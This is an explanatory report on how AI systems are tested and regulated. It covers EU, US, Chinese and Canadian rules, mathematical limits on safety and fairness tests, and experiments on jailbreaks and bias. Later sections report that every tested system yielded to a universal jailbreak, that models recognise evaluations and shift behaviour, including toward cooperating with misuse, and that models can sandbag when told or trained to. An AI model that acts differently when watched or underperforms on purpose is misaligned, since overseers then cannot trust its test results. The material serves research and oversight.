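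The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), its powers include obtaining access to models for its own evaluations, requiring fixes, and imposing fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In serious cases the AI Office can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini adds that the Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers if these fail. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

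The AI Office may not have enough staff for this. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They warned that the compute threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer at the frontier. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain found the office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

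### Disclosure laws in US states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

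*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, but it gives public bodies powers to check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence for later policy, because acting too early could entrench bad rules and waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks.

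SB 53 does not prescribe a particular adversarial simulation or set a pass mark, and the state does not approve models before release. If a developer's tests go badly, the consequences depend largely on what its own framework promised. A developer that breaks its framework or makes false statements about its risks can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A vague framework contains fewer specific commitments that a developer could break, so the level of detail the state expects matters a great deal. Ziosi and colleagues list that level of detail among the choices California still has to make. They regard the law as a first step and want the state to strengthen the evaluation and assessment of models.

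Ziosi and colleagues report that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

Colorado went further in 2024, when it passed the first comprehensive state law on AI. The law would have required companies to manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and lending. The state repealed it on 14 May 2026, before these requirements took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) attributes the repeal to pressure from industry, a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, and criticism, which the governor had voiced when signing the law, that it was too complex.

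The replacement, SB 26-189, is due to apply from January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could delay it. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, for example by ranking people, so it would cover the ranking tool. The provider must describe the tool's known limitations and explain how to monitor it. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool and explain its decision to those it rejects. Rejected applicants can ask for wrong data to be corrected and, where commercially reasonable, for a person to reconsider the decision.

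Colorado's new law does not require a bias audit. A woman rejected for a job could find out how an AI hiring tool affected her own application, but not whether it rejected women more often than men. She could sue under the state's anti-discrimination laws, and the new law divides liability between the tool's provider and the employer according to fault. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law's duties, and until 2030 companies generally get 60 days to fix a curable violation.

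### US federal tests

The federal government's main scheme for frontier models is voluntary. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. Outside evaluators had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so 30 days would be a large improvement.

The tests cover advanced cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, the order makes both the benchmarking process and the threshold for covered models classified. The White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

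Keeping the test tasks secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train their models to do well on them. Secrecy about the threshold causes more problems. Axios reports that companies want to know early whether a model under development is likely to fall under the framework. Without published results or a known pass mark, outsiders also can't tell whether a developer released a model despite poor results.

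Federal agencies have stricter rules for the AI they use. The Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. It gave agencies a year to put minimum practices in place, including testing under realistic conditions before deployment, an impact assessment, and monitoring for changes in the system, its data or its setting.

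An agency that could not meet these requirements had to stop using the system, unless its chief AI officer granted a waiver. This is a stronger consequence than anything in SB 53, although the agency runs or commissions the tests and decides what result is good enough. If a vendor withholds the model or its data, the agency can test the system by sending inputs and observing outputs. The memorandum does not cover private employers.

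### Pass marks in China and impact levels in Canada

China's *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published in 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, sets numerical pass marks for generative AI services offered to the public, such as chatbots. A provider assesses its own service or hires an outside body to do it, and submits the results when it registers the service with the authorities.

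The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. These include discrimination and content that goes against "core socialist values", so the result measures political conformity as well as safety. In a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit stops a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses almost everything. A recommended national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

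These pass marks are clear and easy to check, but they measure only single attempts. A model with a 5% chance of answering any question unacceptably would comfortably meet the 90% mark. But if an attacker asked each question 20 times and the answers were independent, about 64% of the questions would produce at least one unacceptable answer.

A fixed pass mark also rewards repeated testing. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time would reach 90% on a sample of 1,000 answers only about 3% of the time. With ten fresh samples, its provider would have about a one in four chance of getting at least one passing result to submit. A regulator could prevent this by drawing the sample itself or requiring providers to report every attempt.

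Canada uses a score to decide how much scrutiny a system needs. Its 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that make or support administrative decisions in the federal government. A department answers a questionnaire about the system, its data and the people it affects. The resulting score places the system in one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, where the effects may be irreversible.

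The department must test a system's data for unintended bias before using the system, and it monitors the outcomes afterwards. Higher levels add duties such as peer review by outside experts, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. The directive sets no maximum gap between groups, so a system with a high score can still go ahead if the department does the extra work. The department answers the questionnaire itself, which gives it some influence over how strict its duties are.

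### Drift in medical devices and bank models

Medicine and banking had rules for changing models before the AI Act. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance lets a device maker submit a "predetermined change control plan" that describes future changes to an AI model, how the maker will test them and their possible effects. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application each time. In banking, 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency made monitoring models and comparing their predictions with actual outcomes a standard part of supervision. The AI Act will add its own monitoring duties for credit scoring in December 2027 and for high-risk medical devices in August 2028. To avoid duplication, device makers and financial institutions can build these duties into monitoring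 plans they already have under other EU laws, if the protection is equivalent.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Tier | Tests | When | Who tests | Pass mark | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Listed uses, such as hiring, and some products | Bias, attack resistance, consistent performance | Before release, then monitoring; from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider; a notified body for some biometric systems and products | Set by the provider | No release until fixed; authorities can act later |
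| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Adversarial simulation and other evaluations | Before release under the code, then throughout the model's life | Provider, with outsiders for some models | Set by the provider | More safeguards and a new assessment; possible fine or recall |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations, mainly large developers | The developer's own risk assessments | Summaries published at release | Developer; outsiders optional | Set in the developer's framework | Penalties for breaking the framework or disclosure duties |
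| US executive order, June 2026 | Classified threshold | Cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release | Government, if the developer agrees | Not public | None made public |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | High-impact uses by federal agencies | Performance and risks, then monitoring | Before and during use | Agency | Set by the agency | Stop using the system, unless waived |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Tools that materially influence important decisions | None | Duties due from January 2027 | Nobody | None | Not applicable |
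| China's generative AI requirements | Public generative AI services | Harmful content, including discrimination, and refusals | Before launch | Provider or outside body | Yes, such as 90% acceptable answers | Fix before registering |
| Canada's directive | Federal decision systems, in four levels | Bias, then monitoring of outcomes | Before and during use | Department, with peer review at higher levels | None for bias | Department must address the problem |

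## What mathematics shows the tests cannot establish

Four mathematical results limit what the tests can establish, however skilled the testers are. They concern rare failures, conflicting measures of fairness, drift that leaves a model's inputs unchanged, and companies that behave differently under audit. Testers can reduce each of these problems.

### Rare failures

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of its uses, and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By the usual 95% standard, a failure rate remains plausible as long as this chance is at least 5%. The highest plausible rate after *n* clean trials is therefore

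1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

If the office agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%, which would allow up to 300,000 failures in 100 million uses. The true number could also be zero, because 3/*n* is only an upper limit. To lower that limit to 100 failures in 100 million uses, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure.

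Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to sets of harmful prompts, including a widely used one with 520 prompts:

| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts reveal no failure | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | About 30,000 |

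Kaur reviewed eight public test sets. Seven are large enough to test for failures that happen once in 100 prompts, but none is large enough to test for failures that happen once in 1,000. Kaur concludes that such tests are useful for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

These figures assume independent prompts, but test sets often contain many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose 1,000 prompts are divided into groups of 25 similar prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 between results within each group. Under a standard correction, which Kaur treats as an approximation, they are equivalent to about 294 independent prompts. The upper bound then rises from 0.3% to about 1%.

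The bound also assumes that the test cases resemble real use, but attackers look for inputs that testers missed. Kaur points out that a test with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless something links the test cases to real use, because a system could fail on every case of a kind that testers never tried. Prompts in two well-known attack test sets resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare with the test sets.

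For an agent, the risk also depends on what happens after a failed attempt. Testers often divide a dangerous task into steps and start the agent at each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a test with four steps in which the agent fails ten times at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the start, the test can show with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1% for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a step as one. If the agent keeps its progress, the test can show this for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to pass a step in real use than in the test, which the test can't check.

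Testers can learn more from each prompt by measuring its chance of getting a harmful answer, which may be 1 in 10,000 even for a prompt that usually gets a refusal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured these chances for a small set of prompts and extrapolated from the ten highest to much larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts and that attackers wouldn't adapt.

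Other methods make rare failures appear more often during testing, then adjust the estimated failure rate to account for this. The method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weights each answer by how likely the real model would be to give it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model and sample more from partial answers that seem to be leading to a failure. These methods reduce the computation needed to estimate how often a model fails on testers' prompts, but they don't supply the prompts that nobody thought of.

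A skilled red team can also provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red-team campaign would break an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptably safe one 10% of the time. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. Kaur calculates that a fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence, if the unsafe system failed on 1 prompt in 1,000 and the safe one on 1 in 2,000. But if the campaign breaks both kinds of system 90% of the time, a failed campaign doesn't help distinguish them. Red teams therefore need to try their methods on systems already known to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report such results.

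### Fairness measures that conflict

Fairness measures generally conflict when groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is true, such as the share of female applicants who are suited to the job.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a tool can meet three fairness conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. The conditions are that scores are calibrated within each group, that suited people have the same average score in both groups, and that unsuited people do too.

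A short calculation shows why. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *a* the average score of its suited members and *b* the average score of its unsuited members. The group's overall average score is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. Calibration makes this average equal to *p*, so

*p*(1 − *a*) = (1 − *p*)*b*

The second and third conditions require *a* and *b* to be the same in both groups. With perfect prediction, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and the equation holds for any base rate. Otherwise, only one base rate *p* satisfies it, so both groups must share it. The result applies to any method of producing the scores, including scoring by human judges.

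Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict for yes-or-no decisions, using the equation

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For the ranking tool, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuited applicants who advance, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of suited applicants the tool rejects. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of advanced applicants who are suited, and *p* is again the base rate.

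Suppose 50% of men and 25% of women are suited, and the tool has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 for both. For 100 men and 100 women, the results are:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Suited, advanced | 40 | 20 |
| Suited, rejected | 10 | 5 |
| Unsuited, advanced | 10 | 5 |
| Unsuited, rejected | 40 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 6.7% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 25% |

An unsuited man is three times as likely to advance as an unsuited woman. The impact ratio is 0.5, so the tool also fails the four-fifths rule. The provider could equalise the false positive rates by advancing ten more unsuited women, but then only 20 of the 35 women advanced (57%) would be suited, compared with 80% of the men advanced. If it advanced 50 women to match the men's selection rate, at least half of them would be unsuited.

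The same conflict was behind a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova reports that among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as high-risk, but only 23% of the white ones. Journalists at ProPublica cited this kind of difference as evidence of racial bias. Other researchers replied that the scores were well calibrated for both groups. Both sides had measured real properties of the scores, but COMPAS could not have satisfied both measures because the two groups reoffended at different rates.

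The conflict disappears when base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In Chouldechova's equation, it also disappears if the tool never advances an unsuited person, since the false positive rate is then zero for everyone. Equal base rates make it possible for a tool to satisfy all the measures, but don't guarantee that it will. In the earlier bias audit example, half of each group was suited, yet the tool rejected suited women twice as often as suited men.

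Small violations may also be acceptable. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell and Bynum, 2023) shows that if auditors allow a small margin of error, many models can nearly equalise PPV and both error rates, even when base rates differ moderately. Bell and Bynum found such models for five real datasets. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can come very close to meeting their three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so a margin that works for one tool may be too small for another.

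Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate the size of the conflict for scores that are calibrated over the whole population:

total unfairness = mean squared error × (group's share of positives − group's share of negatives)

The total is a weighted sum of the gaps between groups on Kleinberg and colleagues' three conditions. In the table, men are 67% of suited applicants and 40% of unsuited ones, a difference of about 0.27. If a tool's scores had a mean squared error of 0.12, the total would be about 0.032, and halving the error would halve the total. Changing the tool without changing its error only moves unfairness from one measure to another. However, gaps in opposite directions cancel out, so a small total can hide large gaps.

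A law that requires a tool to be "unbiased" without naming a measure lets the provider choose a measure that its tool passes and a critic choose one that it fails. Requiring every measure would not work either. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ between groups.

New York City's audit law measures bias by selection rates, while the EU's AI Act lets providers choose the measure. A sensible choice depends on who each kind of mistake harms. For example, a qualified job applicant has the most to lose from a false negative, and a defendant who would not have reoffended has the most to lose from a false positive. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend any one measure, and mathematics can't determine which one to use.

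### Drift that leaves the inputs unchanged

Concept drift can make a model's decisions wrong without changing its inputs. Suppose a job changes so that experience of working in shops goes from an advantage to a disadvantage:

| Applicants | Share before and after | Suited before | Suited after |
|---|---|---|---|
| With shop experience | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Without shop experience | 50% | 20% | 80% |

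A tool that advances everyone with shop experience is right 80% of the time before the change and 20% afterwards. The CVs look the same, so a detector that reads only CVs is no more likely to raise an alarm after the change. If its false alarm rate is 5%, it will also raise an alarm in 5% of checks after the change.

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the general argument. If the distribution of the inputs stays the same, so does the distribution of any statistic that a monitor calculates from them alone. This includes the tool's scores and its confidence in them, because it calculates both from the CV. When the paper's monitoring system faced pure concept drift, in which only the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, none of its substitute measures changed at all. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026)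 proves that, for models that rank company shares, no summary of the model's predicted errors can detect this kind of drift better than chance.

These proofs assume that the inputs do not change at all. In practice, a job that moves online might also attract different applicants, and an input monitor could detect that change. But Solozobov notes that fraudsters can change their methods while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate payments, so an input monitor is weakest against someone trying to avoid it.

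An employer could try to estimate the tool's accuracy from new CVs without waiting for results. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) shows that this is impossible without assumptions about what has changed. Suppose another tool is right about 90% of applicants with shop experience and 70% of the others, and the share with shop experience falls from 50% to 25%. If the job is still the same, the tool's accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, and the employer can calculate this without waiting for results. If the job has changed too, the estimate could be badly wrong, and the CVs would not reveal the error.

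Even a small sample of fresh labels would show the reversal in the table, but a modest decline is harder to see. With 100 labels, the margin of error on an accuracy of 80% is about 8 percentage points.

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* cites work by Hinder and colleagues showing that no detector based only on a model's errors can find every concept drift, meaning a change in how inputs relate to the right answers. For example, the tool could get better at judging one kind of applicant and worse at another, leaving its total error the same. Errors can also rise just because difficult applications have become more common. Oda finds that standard error-based detectors classify every alarm as concept drift, and proposes a monitor that measures changes in the inputs separately. The monitor still needs labels to measure concept drift.

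### Companies that behave differently under audit

A bias audit is informative only if the auditor sees the system that people will use. A dishonest company could show the auditor one model and deploy another, or give the auditor different answers from those it gives everyone else. Researchers have calculated how much unfairness an audit could miss as a result.

Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider an auditor who checks a tool's decisions about *B* people. The company has to keep those decisions but can change the rest after the audit. However well the auditor chooses whom to check, the company could still widen the gap between two groups' selection rates by at least

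(*N* − *B*)/*s*

as long as *B* is smaller than *N*. Here *s* is the size of the larger group, and *N* is the number of people whose decisions would widen the gap if the company reversed them. Suppose the tool assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women and advances half of each. The gap would widen if the company reversed the decision for any of the 500 rejected men or the 500 advanced women, so *N* is 1,000. After an audit of 200 people, the company could still create a gap of 80 percentage points. After an audit of 800, it could create a gap of 20.

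This is a worst case, because it assumes the company can choose any decision for any person the auditor did not check. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary models, the possible gaps were smaller than the formula gives. Larger audits reduced but did not eliminate them.

An auditor who already knows some of the right answers is harder to deceive. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) propose that auditors collect their own labelled cases and compare the company's answers with them. If the answers look fair but contain more mistakes than a good model should make, the auditor has grounds for suspicion. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also prove that a company that knows exactly what the auditor expects can always appear both fair and honest, so a regulator worried about cheating should keep its labelled cases secret, even if it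 publishes the pass mark.

In experiments on employment data and photographs of celebrities, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that a company could hide gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When they increased the audit from 100 cases to as many as 5,000, the gap a company could hide fell to zero for recognising smiles, an easy task. In the other experiments, some unfairness remained hidden at every audit size they tried. On an easy task, honest models make few mistakes, so altered answers stand out, but on a harder one the auditor has to tolerate more errors. Hiring is probably one of the harder tasks, because even a good tool will often misjudge applicants.

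Ajarra and Basu designed an auditing method that chooses each question based on earlier answers. They prove that it remains accurate when the company can corrupt answers, provided each answer has less than a one-half chance of being corrupted. They also find a trade-off between reliable auditing and keeping the model confidential.

Better access can reduce the problem more directly. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues describe how auditors can independently check the model's answers against a second interface or the model's explanations of its decisions. They also mention cryptographic methods that can ensure the company answers faithfully during an audit, but these need the company's cooperation and are not yet widely used.

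Even if the company is honest, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Kaur notes that a clean result is then weaker evidence than the calculations suggest.

### What the theorems leave open

The theorems do not show how large these problems are in practice. To estimate the risk from rare failures, a regulator would need to know how many independent trials a developer ran and how many failed. Kaur reviewed nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result with exact figures for both. To estimate the size of the fairness conflict, a regulator would need to know how much base rates differ, which employers can rarely measure.

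Records of deployed systems are needed to show how often jobs, diseases or fraud change while the inputs stay the same. How much cheating occurs is even less certain. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point to inconsistencies in data that Meta gave to researchers, and to criticism that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study. Neither example shows how common such discrepancies are, or whether anyone intended to mislead the researchers.

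## Controlled experiments on the tests themselves

Researchers can measure how well a test works by running it on a system with a known flaw, or by changing one condition and seeing whether the result changes. They have done this for adversarial simulations, bias audits and drift detectors. In all three, the results depended heavily on how closely the test matched real use.

### Attacks on safeguards

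To test a model's safeguards, UK AISI's experts pose as attackers and try to extract answers that break the developer's policies. By the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, they had found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

The expert time described earlier rose about 40-fold between two models, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. For the first model, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, but the second required a new jailbreak. The comparison suggests that extra layers of defence can make an attack take much more expert time, although it rests on one success against each model.

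The improvement was also uneven. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some equally recent systems. A model that was hard to jailbreak on biology could be much easier to jailbreak on other subjects, because some safeguards cover only one kind of request. Models with downloadable weights were especially easy to attack, since whoever runs them can switch off their safeguards.

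More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard capability benchmark with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, which UK AISI attributes mainly to how much effort developers put into their defences. A regulator therefore can't assume that a new model is safer than the last one because it is more capable, or that a good result on biology tests extends to fraud.

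These experiments measured whether a model complied, not whether a novice could use the answer. They also cover systems released up to October 2025, and some later results are better, including FAR.AI's for two frontier models in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, states that the company had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. That statement doesn't cover jailbreaks Anthropic would rate as less severe.

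Testing a defence against a fixed set of known attacks tends to overstate its strength. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero.

### Whether models can recognise a test

A test is a poor guide to a model's real behaviour if the model can tell it is being tested and acts differently as a result. Researchers have looked for this ability by asking models directly, examining their internal activity, and checking whether they mention tests unprompted. These methods give very different impressions of how common test recognition is.

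In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) directly asked twelve models about 746 records of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the main purpose was to get something useful or to evaluate the model. A record's score was the share of answers that classified it as a test.

The researchers measured each model's performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test record gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

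Small choices in the method affected these scores. Li and colleagues had six models each judge real sessions produced by all six. The model that produced a session explained about 11% of the variation in scores, though it should have explained none, since all the sessions were real. All the judges rated sessions from Claude models as more like real use. A set of questions that worked well for one model could also lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems, but they warn that such errors can be larger than the differences between models. The upward trend within families is therefore more convincing than the exact ranking.

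Asking a model whether it is being tested might also make it suspicious, and the method assumes that it answers honestly. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on test recognition, reasoning that a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. Their records of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any one company's traffic.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what models write with what happens inside them. Six models with downloadable weights answered each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test three times. Another language model then checked the replies for any sign that the answering model thought it was being tested. Depending on the model, between 94% and nearly 100% of the replies contained none.

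The researchers also built a probe, a formula that calculates a score from a model's internal activity. They based it on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the probe distinguished real users' prompts from test prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. But its score barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation was below 0.19 in every model, and in most models it was no better than that of a random direction in the internal activity.

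The real prompts came from ordinary chats and the test prompts from the honesty test, so the probe may have partly detected differences in subject or style. However, when Heidari and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal in four of the models, those models mentioned tests more often. Their average scores rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. This suggests that the signal is related to recognising tests, even if it isn't a clean measure of recognition.

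Signs of recognition also increased with training. In the larger of two Olmo models, whose developers publish versions from several stages of training, the share of replies with any such sign rose from 0.9% before fine-tuning to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. Li and colleagues cite a much larger rise in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20% to 80% during training, on Anthropic's tests. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that mentions of being tested were significantly more common in Claude Sonnet 5's replies than in those of earlier models.

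Other tests produced far lower rates. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) studied the written reasoning of 15 models when the prompt hinted at a preferred answer. In 11 models, signs that the model recognized a test stayed below 5% in every version of the experiment. The average was 2.7% when the hint came from the user and 0.9% when it came through a tool.

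A rate of test recognition applies only to a particular model on a particular test. If a model rarely mentions being tested in its written reasoning, that is weak evidence that it didn't recognise the test. Frequent mentions are more informative. Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

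### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model acts. Researchers can check this by weakening or strengthening the internal signal associated with test recognition while keeping the task the same.

In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem made reasoning models more or less aware of being tested and measured how often they complied with harmful requests. The direction of the effect varied. One model complied more often when it was more aware of being tested, perhaps because it treated the requests as having no real consequences. Another complied more often when it was less aware, so an ordinary safety test could have made that model look safer than it was.

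Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it in February 2026. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review on the blog thezvi, quotes a passage saying that weakening the signal led to "modest increases" in some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up. Weakening it had little effect on the company's other measures.

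Anthropic offered two explanations. The model may be more willing to assist misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model spots suspicious requests. In that case, the experiment removed a defence that would also operate in real use, and the original test result was about right. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, although they have opposite implications for a regulator. For a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again reported signs that the model recognised tests, and that it reasoned about how its answers would be graded, with "only modest behavioral effects".

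A calculation shows how much recognition could matter in the worst case. Suppose the office agent never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves in a share *q* of cases when it doesn't. It recognises a share *h* of tests and wrongly suspects a share *f* of real tasks. Testers then see a failure rate of (1 − *h*)*q*, while users experience a rate of (1 − *f*)*q*. The real rate is higher than the measured one by a factor of

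(1 − *f*)/(1 − *h*)

If the agent recognises 80% of tests and wrongly suspects 20% of real tasks, which is roughly what an AUROC of 0.88 allows, the factor is 4. The earlier upper bound of 0.3% on the agent's failure rate, based on 1,000 test tasks without a failure, would then rise to 1.2%. Testers could bring it back to 0.3% by running four times as many tasks. But if the agent recognised 99% of tests, the factor would be 80, and if it recognised all of them, testers could learn nothing about its behaviour in use from any number of clean results. The trend towards better recognition in newer models therefore matters more than today's modest effects.

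A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. UK AISI told models to underperform and then tried to detect it. With small models, probes that read internal activity worked well on both easy and hard tasks. Monitors that read only the model's answers and reasoning became less accurate as the tasks got harder.

Both methods were less accurate when tested on a larger model that used tools on a more complex task. Models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and the monitors sometimes flagged these as deliberate. UK AISI also found that sandbagging was harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had simply told it to underperform. As of December 2025, UK AISI had never detected a model sandbagging without being told or trained to, but given the weaknesses in its detectors,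 it could have missed cases.

### Bias that simple tests missed

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) examined whether language models that looked fair in a simple hiring test stayed fair in a more realistic one. They used matched pairs to look for gaps by race and gender. In the main experiments, the models read real résumés from information technology workers and decided whether to interview each candidate. The prompt also included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate.

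In the simple version, the instructions against discrimination seemed to work, and four models with downloadable weights showed gaps of less than about 2 percentage points. The researchers then kept the instructions the same but added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. With details about Meta, the racial gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

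That change could determine the result of an audit. If a model interviewed 50% of Black candidates and 48% of white ones, the impact ratio would be 0.96. If it interviewed 50% and 39%, the ratio would be 0.78, below the 0.8 minimum under the four-fifths rule.

The commercial models GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash also developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included the details about Meta and they had to answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to explain their reasoning first, but returned when the prompt asked them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this last test because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone, so the Claude results reflect a change of model as well as a change of prompt.

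Average gaps reached 12 points across the study, and 15 points with some wordings of the anti-discrimination instruction. Whenever adding realistic details produced a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was responsible, but gaps of similar size remained when they removed it. Gao and colleagues' later test of 14 models found smaller gaps, mostly in the same direction.

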